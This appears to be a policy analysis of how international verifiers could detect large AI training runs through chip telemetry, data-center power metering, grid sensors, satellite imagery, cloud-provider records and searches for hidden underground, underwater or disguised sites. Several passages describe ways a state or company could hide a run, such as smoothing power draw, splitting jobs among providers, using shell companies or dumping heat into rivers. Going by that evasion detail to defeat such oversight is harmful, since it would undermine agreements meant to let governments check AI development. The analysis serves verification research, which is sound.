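In 2024, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, help enforce AI rules by keeping records and checking what their customers do. A customer could try to evade these checks by splitting a large training run among several providers. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that catching this depends on each provider recognizing training on its own machines. In a 2025 RAND paper, Baker and colleagues judged measures of this kind too coarse to verify an agreement.

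Researchers have since tested how well the classification works. Rahman and Tajdari used self-reported readings from Nvidia chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one H200, a successor to the H100. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole data center's power supply.

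| Study | Readings per second | Data | Overall result | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% classified correctly |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds each | 97% of ordinary recordings classified correctly | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
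| Kimpson and colleagues | 2 or more | Simulated power records | At least 96% of undisguised training caught, with 1% false alarms | 87% caught within a day |

These results are impressive, but each depends on something that a remote observer lacks.

Rahman and Tajdari's readings cover nine quantities, including power, temperature and memory use. A cloud provider can collect them from its customers' chips at no extra cost. A state that owns the chips also controls the software that reports the readings, so it could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and say their method would need special hardware to prevent tampering. The classifier also wrongly labeled about 3% of non-training runs as training. At that rate, it would flag about 3,000 of 100,000 chips doing only inference. A regulator could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

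Gargiulo and Kulp's probe belongs to the verifier, so the chip's owner can't fake its readings with software. Their classifier uses 30 features of each recording that don't depend on how much power the chip drew, so it avoids the problem that training and inference draw similar average power. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power, with its own pattern of frequencies, when the chip updated the model's parameters. Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28% to 69%.

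However, the probe doesn't register changes slower than 34 cycles per second, so the recordings show fine detail within an iteration but miss the one-second rhythm of a large cluster. The power supplies between a chip and the site's grid connection smooth out much of the fine detail. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one chip, and they expect a real scheme to need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

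### Following the rhythm at the facility meter

Kimpson and colleagues come closest to what an outside observer might want, because they need only one meter for the whole facility. Their software looks for the regular beat of the iterations. It divides a five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It then finds the path through the pieces with the highest score:

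score = average over pieces of (strength at the chosen frequency − penalty for moving from the last one)

Strength here is the logarithm of how far that frequency stands above the typical one in the same piece. The penalty is there because a real beat drifts slowly, for example when chips overheat or a network link gets congested, but doesn't jump around. Training therefore scores high, while inference, which has no steady beat, scores low. In one example, an inference site scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of 0.91.

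The path-following software, which allows for drift, caught every simulated run, whether the frequency was steady or drifted by 0.4 hertz. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98% of the runs when the frequency was steady but only 23% when it drifted.

A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied to each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day, would raise about three false alarms daily at an honest inference site. Kimpson and colleagues address this by combining the evidence from successive periods. With the combined test, only 3 of 2,000 simulated honest sites set off an alarm in a day.

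Of the eight ways tested to disguise training, only one kept a sizable share of runs hidden, 13% after a full day, and it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good small model. If the reference run needed the same increase, it would take about 280 days instead of 145 on the same chips. The same increase may not apply, since the test model had only 30 million parameters.

The main weakness is that all the power records came from a model of a data center. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of the model on published measurements, but they wrote the inference part themselves and did not check it against real records. The simulated training runs had between 0.5 and 1.5 iterations per second, whereas Choukse and colleagues found that dips in power can be tens of seconds apart. That would put some runs below the range of frequencies that the software searches. A verifier could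 extend the range downward by analyzing longer pieces of the power record.

Mauricio Baker, the lead author of the RAND paper, is also an author of this one, which calls power metering a promising part of verification. The two judgments can be reconciled because the new method needs much finer readings than a cloud provider routinely keeps. In Patel and colleagues' clusters, the system that reported power for whole rows of racks took a reading every two seconds. At that rate, the software in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations did no better than chance. It also failed on most runs when the meter averaged power over a full second, because the high-power and low-power halves of an iteration then largely cancel out.

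### Who could record the trace from outside

These proposals need only modest hardware, but the meter has to be installed on the site's own power supply, where the owner can't interfere with it, and that requires consent. A remote observer would need to get the same record from outside the site.

Satellites can't track power draw as closely as a meter can. Even with the 20 passes a day that SatVu hopes to offer, satellites would take one image every 72 minutes, while a meter reading twice a second would take 8,640 readings in that time. At three passes a week, the meter would take about 400,000 readings between images.

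A satellite that observed the site continuously wouldn't help much either, because the water in the cooling loops smooths out fast changes. With the 1,000 tonnes of water assumed earlier, a 67-megawatt drop lasting half a second changes the water temperature by less than a hundredth of a degree. A 30-second pause for a checkpoint would change it by about half a degree, which is smaller than the errors Bernstein found when he measured roofs from orbit.

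Slow changes in power draw can show up in thermal images. If an inference site is much busier at noon than at 4 a.m., its cooling units will give off more heat at noon, and frequent day and night images might show the difference. But thermal images measure load so roughly that the daily cycle would have to be very large to be visible, and a satellite that always passes at the same hour would miss it.

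Grid records are better for this purpose. Choukse and colleagues explain that utilities compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A government that obtained such records, probably through spies, could follow a site's daily cycle closely but could not see the one-second swings in power draw.

A strong daily cycle in power draw is good evidence that a site serves users, but it doesn't rule out training. Suppose a site's power draw varies between 500 and 800 megawatts each day. The 300 megawatts that vary probably serve users, but the constant 500 could supply three reference runs at 165 megawatts each. Steady power draw doesn't prove training either, since cryptocurrency mines and bulk inference can be just as steady.

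### Sensors on the public grid

An observer might instead look for the fast swings on the public grid, since the servers' power supplies don't remove them completely. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the synchronized jumps in a training job's power draw reach the substation and the point where the site connects to the grid. NVIDIA warns that other customers may notice voltage spikes or sags when a data center's load changes suddenly.

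Power engineers have also detected comparable swings from other sources. Choukse and colleagues cite an incident in January 2019 in which a faulty generating unit in Florida caused an oscillation of about 200 megawatts at its source, which stopped only when operators disconnected the unit. The reference run's swing would be about a third as large. Grid engineers worry about training because its power draw can rise and fall at the natural frequencies at which long transmission lines and generators oscillate. A match would make the signal easier to detect far away, but the grid company would also work hardest to prevent one.

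The largest relevant set of sensors outside data center sites is in American homes, where Whisker Labs monitors power quality with about 770,000 sensors. Almost 90% of US households are within half a mile of one. According to heise online's *AI energy hunger*, Bloomberg analyzed readings from February to October 2024 with Whisker Labs and the market research firm DC Byte, and found that more than half of the monitored homes with the worst power distortion were within 20 miles of major data centers. About 3.7 million people live in the worst-affected areas.

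This is weak evidence about data centers and almost no evidence about training. Uptime Institute's *Are data centers to blame for power quality issues?* (2025) points out that a correlation doesn't show that data centers caused the distortion, and that many data centers correct their own power quality. Places with many data centers also have many other large users of electricity. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 1,250 square miles, so even a real effect wouldn't identify a particular building.

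The sensors were also measuring what Data Center Dynamics describes as "bad harmonics", which are distortions in the electricity supply at multiples of the grid's frequency (60 hertz in the United States). The power draw of a training run rises and falls much more slowly, about once a second. An ordinary cloud data center or a factory full of power electronics can produce harmonics too, so finding them wouldn't show that anyone is training a model.

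A more useful sensor would sit close to the power line that feeds the site and measure the magnetic field around the wire, which changes with the current. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe works this way, but it wraps around the cable. A sensor on public land would pick up a much weaker field mixed with the fields of other wires, and neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson and colleagues tested a sensor at a distance.

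Such sensors would also be much easier to place in some countries than in others. A foreign government could probably rent a house near a data center in Virginia. Doing the same near a military site in a closed country is risky espionage, and the host government could shut the operation down once it found the device.

### Why the pattern is fragile

Grid companies most want to eliminate the power swings that would be easiest to detect from outside. Utilities limit how fast a customer's load may change and how much it may vary at sensitive frequencies, so AI companies have good reason to smooth their power draw even if they have nothing to hide.

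Choukse and colleagues compare the main ways to smooth swings in power draw. Software can give chips extra work to fill the dips. Newer Nvidia chips have a built-in setting that stops their power from falling below a chosen floor. Batteries or similar storage in the racks can charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues based on a record from a real training job, a floor at 90% of rated power increased the job's energy use by 10.5%.

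Even that floor doesn't flatten the power draw completely. The chips can briefly exceed their rated power by 10%, which leaves a range of at least 20%. For 100,000 chips rated at 700 watts each, that would allow a swing of 14 megawatts. A good meter on the site's supply could detect this, but a few miles away it would probably be lost among other loads. Choukse and colleagues also recommend adding storage, partly because some utilities set tighter limits than the chips can meet.

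*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a software smoother on a region-scale training cluster "completely mitigated" the training pulses. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads the effect of a sudden 80% drop in the rack's power over tens of seconds on the grid. If equipment like this becomes standard, the absence of pulses will be weak evidence that a site is not training.

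In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, using storage to partly fill the dips in power draw did not hide a training run from their software. They did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load entirely, which they agree would erase the signal from the outside meter. They suggest putting a second meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, since the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. A verifier would need access to the site to use either meter.

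A regular rhythm in power draw can also come from something other than training. Kimpson and colleagues measured one chip whose own power controller caused a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz. Servers that process prompts in bulk may also run in regular cycles. A verifier could learn a site's normal rhythms and discount them, but only with access to the hardware.

Training can also draw power without a strong, regular rhythm. Chips that produce attempts for reinforcement learning don't have to work in step, so the outside meter could miss the 40% of the reference run that those attempts took up in the earlier example.

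A single site often runs many jobs at once. In simulations, the software still found the main training run when it accounted for only 20% of the variable power. The mix of jobs is a serious problem for checking a threshold, however. If the rule allows small training runs and fine-tuning, a lawful site will have several beats, and the verifier has to work out which jobs produce them and how large each job is. Kimpson and colleagues say this would also require measurements of total energy, which give only a loose limit on how much computation an uncooperative operator has done.

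The beat doesn't identify the model either. If it stops on Friday and resumes at a slightly different frequency on Monday, the developer may have started a new run or continued the old one with different settings. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations per model would treat those two cases differently, but the power record could look the same in both.

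## Training inside commercial cloud capacity

A power meter might detect the regular power fluctuations of a training run without indicating whose run it was. A verifier also needs attribution, which means knowing whose computation runs at a site, because agreements bind particular states and the companies under their control. If meter readings proved that someone had trained a banned model in a Malaysian data center, the verifier would still have to work out which party, if any, had violated the agreement.

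Images help very little here. Epoch AI warns that even the most thorough study of a site may not show who is using the chips or what share each user has. Developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and both often keep the details of a given site secret. Epoch has estimates of the power and chips at Google's Omaha site, but it lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, only as a "speculative" user.

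### How customers rent a data center

A cloud customer opens an account and requests chips online, and the provider's software assigns servers to the job. One customer may use eight chips for an afternoon while another reserves whole data halls for years, and their servers can sit in neighboring racks and share a cooling plant. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, cloud capacity is often shared between customers, and a third party decides when new machines become available.

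A cloud provider may not own the building that houses its servers. In colocation, a landlord leases floor space, power and cooling to tenants, who bring their own servers. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio combines colocation space with Meta's own buildings and weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media.

A company that rents computing capacity can also rent it out to others. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents some of its capacity to Google, while Google rents out a large part of its own. So a developer could buy computing time from a reseller, which leases servers from a cloud company, which leases the data hall from a landlord. Each supplier knows its own customer but may know nothing about that customer's customers.

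Epoch's figures for four large sites show how often the owner and the user differ:

| Site | Owner of the chips | Main user | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Colossus 1, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceX | xAI, then Anthropic | about 300,000 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | Possibly Google DeepMind | 199,000 |

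xAI built Colossus 1 for its own use, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The site is big enough for three reference runs at once. An analyst comparing images from before and after the deal would have seen the same halls, chillers and turbines, and would have learned of the new tenant from the news.

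Epoch's estimates of who uses how much computing power also come from text. Its best figure is for OpenAI, which disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch converts that to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and gets a similar answer from reports of OpenAI's cloud spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the figures for the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta are much less certain because neither company publishes how it divides its chips between AI research and its other businesses.

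### The reference run as a share of a fleet

The reference run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for about 145 days. By Epoch's count, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025; an earlier edition of the count gave about 15 million. About 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if new chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

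Google is the largest single owner, with about 5 million sold to it and, under the three-month assumption, about 4 million running. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, whose customers include companies that pay to use Google's own models.

| Pool of computing capacity, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share the reference run would take |
|---|---|---|
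| Sold worldwide | 20 million | 0.5% |
| Running worldwide, three-month delay | 16 million | 0.6% |
| Running worldwide, six-month delay | 12 million | 0.8% |
| Running at Google, three-month delay | 4 million | 2.5% |
| Google's cloud business, at half of that | 2 million | 5% |

The run's share of the world total would still be small if these estimates were somewhat wrong. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its figures a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction, and the same margin on the world total would put the run's share between 0.3% and 0.8%. The shares are also a year old and have almost certainly fallen since. Epoch expects the world's stock to roughly triple in 2026, as it did in 2025, which would bring it to about 60 million and the run's share to under 0.2%.

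This growth makes it hopeless to search for the run by looking for new hardware. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, chipmakers sold more than 13 million that year, enough to equip another reference run every three days. A developer who rents doesn't need new chips, because the provider can reassign existing ones from other customers.

Extra heat could still reveal the run if its chips would otherwise have been idle. If an idle chip draws 10% of its rated power and a training chip draws 76%, in line with the H100 measurements described earlier, switching 100,000 idle H100-equivalents to training would raise the average power draw of Google's running fleet by less than two percentage points. The same switch at Abilene alone would raise the average there by about 6.5 points, for instance from 67% to 73.5% of capacity. Epoch considers 60 to 80% typical for the data centers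 it tracks, so neither 67% nor 73.5% would look unusual.

The run would be harder to hide at Omaha, because 100,000 H100-equivalents are half of the site's computing capacity. Starting them all from idle would raise the site's average power draw by 33 points. But the servers and network for a 165-megawatt run cost about $4.3 billion at Epoch's rate of $26 billion per gigawatt, and a provider has little reason to leave that much equipment idle. The run would more likely take over chips that had been serving users. The average would then rise by about 12 points if those chips had been drawing 53%, the low figure for the serving campus described earlier, and fall slightly if they had been drawing 80%.

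Epoch's 60 to 80% range describes differences between sites, not how much one site varies from month to month. A verifier might well notice a 12-point jump that lasted 145 days using a precise meter outside a single site, but wouldn't notice it using a satellite that generally can't distinguish a 40% load from an 80% load.

### Computing rented across borders

Chinese companies are the best-documented users of chips located in another country. US export controls stop them from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips, but for years nothing stopped them from renting those chips abroad. Tan explained in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (May 2026) that such rentals were legal even when the data center was in the United States. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had rented Nvidia chips from Oracle for use in the United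 States.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese firms rent about 1.03 million H100-equivalents of computing power abroad, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million. It assigns a range to each known overseas project, adds a multiplier for unreported projects, and calculates the total many times using randomly drawn values. The author calls this part of the estimate "the mother of all uncertainties".

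King (2026) instead set bounds in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't run clouds, and the chips that US frontier laboratories use. That left about 9 million that anybody could rent. Her lower bound, about 670,000, is the total from deals that journalists have reported. She thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

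The two estimates roughly agree, but both depend heavily on the same press reports of deals, so their agreement gives less support than agreement between independent estimates would. Unreported leases are missing from King's lower bound and enter ChinaTalk's estimate only through a guessed multiplier.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting the part they rent abroad leaves about 1.8 million in China. A rival government that photographed every data center in China and estimated each one's capacity perfectly would miss about 37% of the computing power available to Chinese firms. If the rented part varies across ChinaTalk's range and the 1.8 million stays fixed, the share missed is between 25% and 50%.

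Satellites can photograph data centers in Malaysia as easily as in China, but the images don't show whether a tenant is Chinese. Epoch lists one Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya, at 473 megawatts of IT power, enough for nearly three reference runs at 165 megawatts each, and its cooling plant would look the same whoever rented the chips. A survey by territory would credit that capacity to Malaysia, and would make the same mistake in the United States by counting ByteDance's rented chips as American. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its database was in the United States and 15% was in China, but it notes that a machine's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, since many are available through the cloud.

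Some of the reported deals are large enough to matter for the reference run. The table below counts each Nvidia Blackwell chip (the B200 and its relatives) as 2.5 H100-equivalents and assumes the tenant uses the whole lease for one run.

| Tenant | Location | Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to finish the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | 5,750 | 6.9 years |
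| Moonshot, in talks | Europe | 8,000 or more Blackwell | 20,000 or more | 2 years or less |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200 | 37,500 | 13 months |
| ByteDance, planned | Malaysia | 36,000 B200 | 90,000 | 161 days |
| Tencent, through Oracle | Southeast Asia | 100,000, type not stated | 100,000 to 250,000 | 58 to 145 days |

Tan describes INF Tech's lease and Tencent's Japanese lease. The ByteDance figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Awesome Capital's *ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describes the Oracle deal. Moonshot mainly wants its European clusters for inference but has also asked about training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

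Signal delay between China and the data centers does not seem to prevent Chinese firms from using their rented capacity for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason for doubt. The chips in a training run exchange data with one another inside the building, and the developer in Beijing only needs to send instructions and data and collect the finished model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, the two companies already train their leading models in Southeast Asian data centers that non-Chinese companies operate. A better reason for doubt is that the million chips are divided among many leases, most of them too small for the reference run.

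### Why the size of the run matters more to a bookkeeper

These percentages understate how unusual the run would be, because one customer renting 100,000 chips is very different from 100,000 customers renting one each. A training run of this size needs its chips without interruption for months, and it works best when they are close together and connected by very fast links. Few providers can supply that. According to Epoch AI, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Of the five leases in the table above, only two could finish the reference run within a year. Tan similarly points out that INF Tech's chips are enough to adjust an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one.

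The objection is right, and renting is therefore a poor way to hide the run from the provider. The run would use about 350 million chip-hours over 145 days. The provider would have a contract, a bill and a record of which servers worked together, and could get a good idea of what they were doing if it chose to look. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor customers' computations, partly to protect privacy, but that they have the technical means to do so.

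A regulator could use those records without special instruments if it had the authority to demand them. Tan suggests an audit whenever a customer uses more than a set amount of computing.

Cloud providers' records also have gaps. Tan lists shell companies that hide who the customer is, private networks that hide where the customer connects from, and training runs split among several clusters so that no provider sees the total. If the customer buys through a reseller, the provider's records may show only the reseller.

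The gap is wider when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google DeepMind trains on Google's chips, so no outside provider has a contract to hand over. The same would be true of a state trying to conceal a training run in its own cloud. Provider records are good evidence against a customer, but a verifier would need some way to check them before relying on them against the provider.

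Access to the records is also very uneven. US law lets the government collect intelligence from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad, which Tan mentions as an argument for letting Chinese firms keep renting from them. China has no such power over Oracle or Amazon. But *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms rent chips overseas. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, none would answer.

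Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware, and it requires Southeast Asian providers that want partner status to use its tracking system. Overhead imagery would not show whether a partner had broken the 51% rule, so Nvidia would have to check with tracking data and customer lists.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes that cloud providers and laboratories keep tamper-evident records and report narrow extracts to a body that both governments run. It adds that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other countries that host the chips. It also says states might refuse because records detailed enough to expose a banned run could reveal how a laboratory works and how fast a country can mobilize its computing power.

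Such a body could use satellite images to roughly check the providers' totals. If a provider declared 100,000 H100-equivalents at a site whose cooling plant could support a million, the images would show that the declaration was false. A modest understatement would be much harder to detect. Suppose a provider declares a million H100-equivalents and accounts for all of them customer by customer, and analysts also estimate a million from the cooling plant. If that estimate can be off by a factor of 1.4, the site could hold 1.4 million, leaving room for four undeclared reference runs.

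## Underground, underwater and disguised sites

Analysts can watch a data center even if its owner has declared too few chips. They would have less evidence if a state put the chips in a mine, on the seabed or inside what looks like an ordinary factory. Researchers disagree about whether a large site could stay hidden this way.

Epoch AI thinks a gigawatt project would be very hard to hide, and argues that comparisons between AI development and the secret Manhattan Project are therefore misleading. The cooling systems are huge and must stand outdoors because densely packed chips give off too much heat for wall vents to expel. Construction also takes thousands of people from many organizations. About 3,000 were working at the Abilene site in July 2025.

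Baker and colleagues expect that an underwater or otherwise hidden data center would be hard to find with satellite images and public information if its owner also keeps good security. But they think hiding a site would cost more than building in the open and require more accomplices, who might reveal it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Both rely partly on people revealing the secret, which doesn't help an observer who has only satellites. Epoch's point about cooling does help that observer, but its examples come from companies with no reason to hide. The two groups are also considering sites of different sizes. A gigawatt could power roughly four to six reference runs, while Baker and colleagues worry about sites starting at thousands of chips, or perhaps 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart agree with Baker and colleagues about small sites, and think a state could probably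 hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which draws about as much power as 5,500 American homes.

The reference run, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, falls between these sizes. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Its evidence for detecting sites that aren't hidden comes from one image classifier, written by Joshua Clymer, which caught every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. There is no comparable test on deliberately hidden sites.

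### What companies have built so far

The published underwater projects are far smaller than the reference run. The table uses figures collected in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, many of them from the companies themselves.

| Project | Power | Status | Copies needed to supply 165 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Project Natick, phase 2, off Orkney, Scotland | 0.24 MW | Ran from June 2018 to July 2020 | About 690 |
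| Highlander, off Shanghai | 2.3 MW | Entered operation in May 2026, with 24 MW planned | 72 |
| Subsea Cloud's Jules Verne, Washington State | About 1 MW, as advertised | No independent confirmation that it runs | 165 |
| NetworkOcean, San Francisco Bay | At least 0.5 MW, planned | Not yet in the water | Up to 330 |

Highlander's Shanghai building is only partly submerged. The company also has two commercial capsules off Hainan, in southern China. Each holds about 400 servers, and the company eventually wants to have 100 capsules there.

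Repairs are the main obstacle to building larger underwater sites. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, the reference run would have one every half hour. A technician on land can reseat a loose network plug in minutes, but an underwater operator has to bring up the capsule or leave the fault alone and rely on spares. Frequent repairs would help an observer because ships would keep returning to the same spot.

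Data centers in mines and bunkers are an established business, and technicians can walk into them. TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers*, which uses Iron Mountain's WPA-1 site in western Pennsylvania as its example, lists physical security and steady temperatures among the attractions. Norway's Lefdal Mine data center, in a former olivine mine beside a fjord, has advertised room for about 200 megawatts at full build-out. That would be enough for the reference run, but it isn't the power the site draws today. These projects show that engineers can run computers underground, but not whether they could hide them there, because the owners advertise the locations.

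### Where the heat has to go

The reference run's computers turn 120 to 210 megawatts of electricity into heat. Cooling equipment and other overhead add about 30%, which the figures below exclude. Rock can't absorb much of this heat, which spreads only about 4 meters into granite in 145 days. The floor area estimated earlier for the reference run in ordinary racks is 31,000 square meters. Warming a 4-meter layer of rock all around a hall of that size by 20 °C would absorb less than 1% of the heat. The rest has to leave through shafts, tunnels or pipes.

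Heat takes centuries to rise through 100 meters of rock, so the ground above the hall is no warmer than the ground around it. Wasil and colleagues are right that the heat is hard to mask, but a thermal satellite would have to look for it at the outlets, which may be some distance from the hall.

How visible an outlet is depends mostly on how much air or water carries the heat away:

temperature rise = heat per second ÷ (heat capacity × flow)

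Warming a cubic meter of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4.2 million joules, compared with about 1,200 for a cubic meter of air. The lake figure below comes from rescaling a calculation in the underwater study. That calculation assumes that the heat spreads across 300 meters and moves away at half a centimeter per second.

| Where the heat goes | Effect of 120 to 210 MW |
|---|---|
| Air, warmed by 10 °C | 10,000 to 17,000 cubic meters of warm air per second |
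| Evaporating water | 4,300 to 7,600 tonnes of water per day |
| River carrying 10 cubic meters per second | 2.9 to 5.0 °C warmer |
| River carrying 100 cubic meters per second | 0.3 to 0.5 °C warmer |
| Calm lake in summer, when only the top 10 meters mix | 1.9 to 3.3 °C warmer |
| Cooling system of a 1,000 MW nuclear plant | 6 to 11% more heat than the plant already gives off |

Air cooling is the easiest kind to detect. At 10 meters per second, the airflow would need 1,000 to 1,700 square meters of openings, about the combined cross-section of 15 to 25 two-lane road tunnels. Evaporative cooling needs far less air, but the site would have to draw as much water as a town of roughly 15,000 to 25,000 people, and its towers would give off visible vapor in cool, damp weather.

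Rivers are harder to assess. An analyst can compare the water upstream and downstream of a suspected site in one image, which cancels out most of the weather. A 3 °C difference in a small river would stand out, but a tributary or a shaded bank could cause a difference of 0.4 °C. The best place to look is the outlet, before the water mixes. If the water leaves 10 °C warmer than it came in, the reference run would discharge 3 to 5 cubic meters per second. The warm streak along the bank would be too narrow to see in the 100-meter thermal pixels of Landsat, a US satellite program, but it might show up in HotSat-2's 3.5-meter pixels. HotSat-2 records a band that is poorly suited to measuring exact water temperatures, though a contrast within one image may be enough.

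At sea, currents usually dilute a data center's heat until it warms the surface by less than the natural variation in temperature, which is 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the steadier ocean basins. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* therefore considers thermal detection unlikely except in shallow, calm water.

A power plant is probably the hardest disguise to detect. A nuclear plant gives off about twice as much heat as it produces electricity, and its output changes for many ordinary reasons. Researchers have used satellites to track warm water as far as 100 kilometers from South Korea's 5,900-megawatt Younggwang nuclear plant, but the reference run would add only 1 or 2% to that plant's heat. The missing electricity would be a better clue. If a 1,000-megawatt plant supplied the reference run on its own grounds, the site's heat would rise by 6 to 11%, while the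 power it sent to the grid would fall by 12 to 21%. Satellites don't record that fall, but grid data might, if a government could obtain them.

These calculations also help settle the dispute over scale. A gigawatt would warm the river flowing at 100 cubic meters per second by 2.4 °C, or raise the nuclear plant's cooling load by half. Ten megawatts would warm the river by only 0.02 °C. Epoch AI is therefore right about gigawatt sites almost anywhere, as Baker and colleagues are about 10-megawatt sites. For the reference run, Epoch is right if the heat goes into the air, but Baker and colleagues are right if it goes into a large river, the sea or a big power plant. The reference run will need less power as chips improve. If it needs only 20 megawatts by mid-2028, as Epoch's projection for Omaha implies, it will be among the small sites that are hard to find.

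### Power, rock, traffic and water supply

A buried or disguised site still needs electricity. With cooling and other overhead, the reference run takes 155 to 275 megawatts, which normally requires a high-voltage line and a substation. An observer can see both, but factories that run around the clock and the cryptocurrency mines mentioned earlier have them too. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 mining sites in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts.

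Scher and Thiergart think a state might also generate the power covertly. They point to US naval reactors, the largest of which produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. But a power plant on the site makes the heat harder to hide. If a reactor turns a third of its heat into electricity, the reactor and data center together would release 465 to 825 megawatts of heat during the reference run, three times as much as the data center alone.

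Digging an underground hall produces a large pile of waste rock. If the 31,000-square-meter hall is 8 meters high, miners would have to remove about 250,000 cubic meters of rock, or 670,000 tonnes. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so a pile 10 meters high would cover 3.7 hectares, or about 370 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. With racks as dense as Nvidia's newest, the hall would need only about an eighth of the floor area, but the pile would still fill nearly 50 pixels. An observer should therefore notice a new excavation on this scale. But road tunnels, hydropower stations and ordinary mines leave similar piles, and a state that reuses an old mine may leave no new pile.

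How much construction traffic stands out also depends on the type of site. If labor scales with power, the 3,000 workers at Abilene, which its builder plans to expand to 1.2 gigawatts, suggest 390 to 690 workers for the reference run. They would need a camp, a road and parking in empty country, but would blend in with the people already at a working factory.

Ship traffic is the strongest clue to an underwater site. The underwater study counts about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them could lay the power cables that a site this large needs. Commercial ships broadcast their positions by radio, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transmitter off. Shipyards able to build large pressure vessels are also few and well known. But these methods work only during construction and repairs, so if the cable was laid before monitoring began, the best chance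 of detecting the site has passed.

The transformers at an underwater site would also hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and the study estimates that a floating listening device could pick up the sound from about 5 to 20 kilometers away. Most of that range lies inside the host's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from shore. Wind farms, ships and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so an observer would still have to identify the source.

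Water supply is a useful clue mainly in dry places. A new pipeline big enough to supply a town would be hard to explain in an uninhabited desert, but it wouldn't stand out in a river valley full of mills.

### Disguised and converted buildings

The underwater study ranks disguise as the easiest of the three options because equipment would arrive in normal shipments and workers could come and go without attracting attention.

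Comparing a building's cooling with its floor area, the test described earlier for AI chips, can also expose a disguised site. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would occupy roughly 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of large cooling towers would therefore be suspicious beside a 2,000-square-meter "warehouse", though normal beside a chemical plant.

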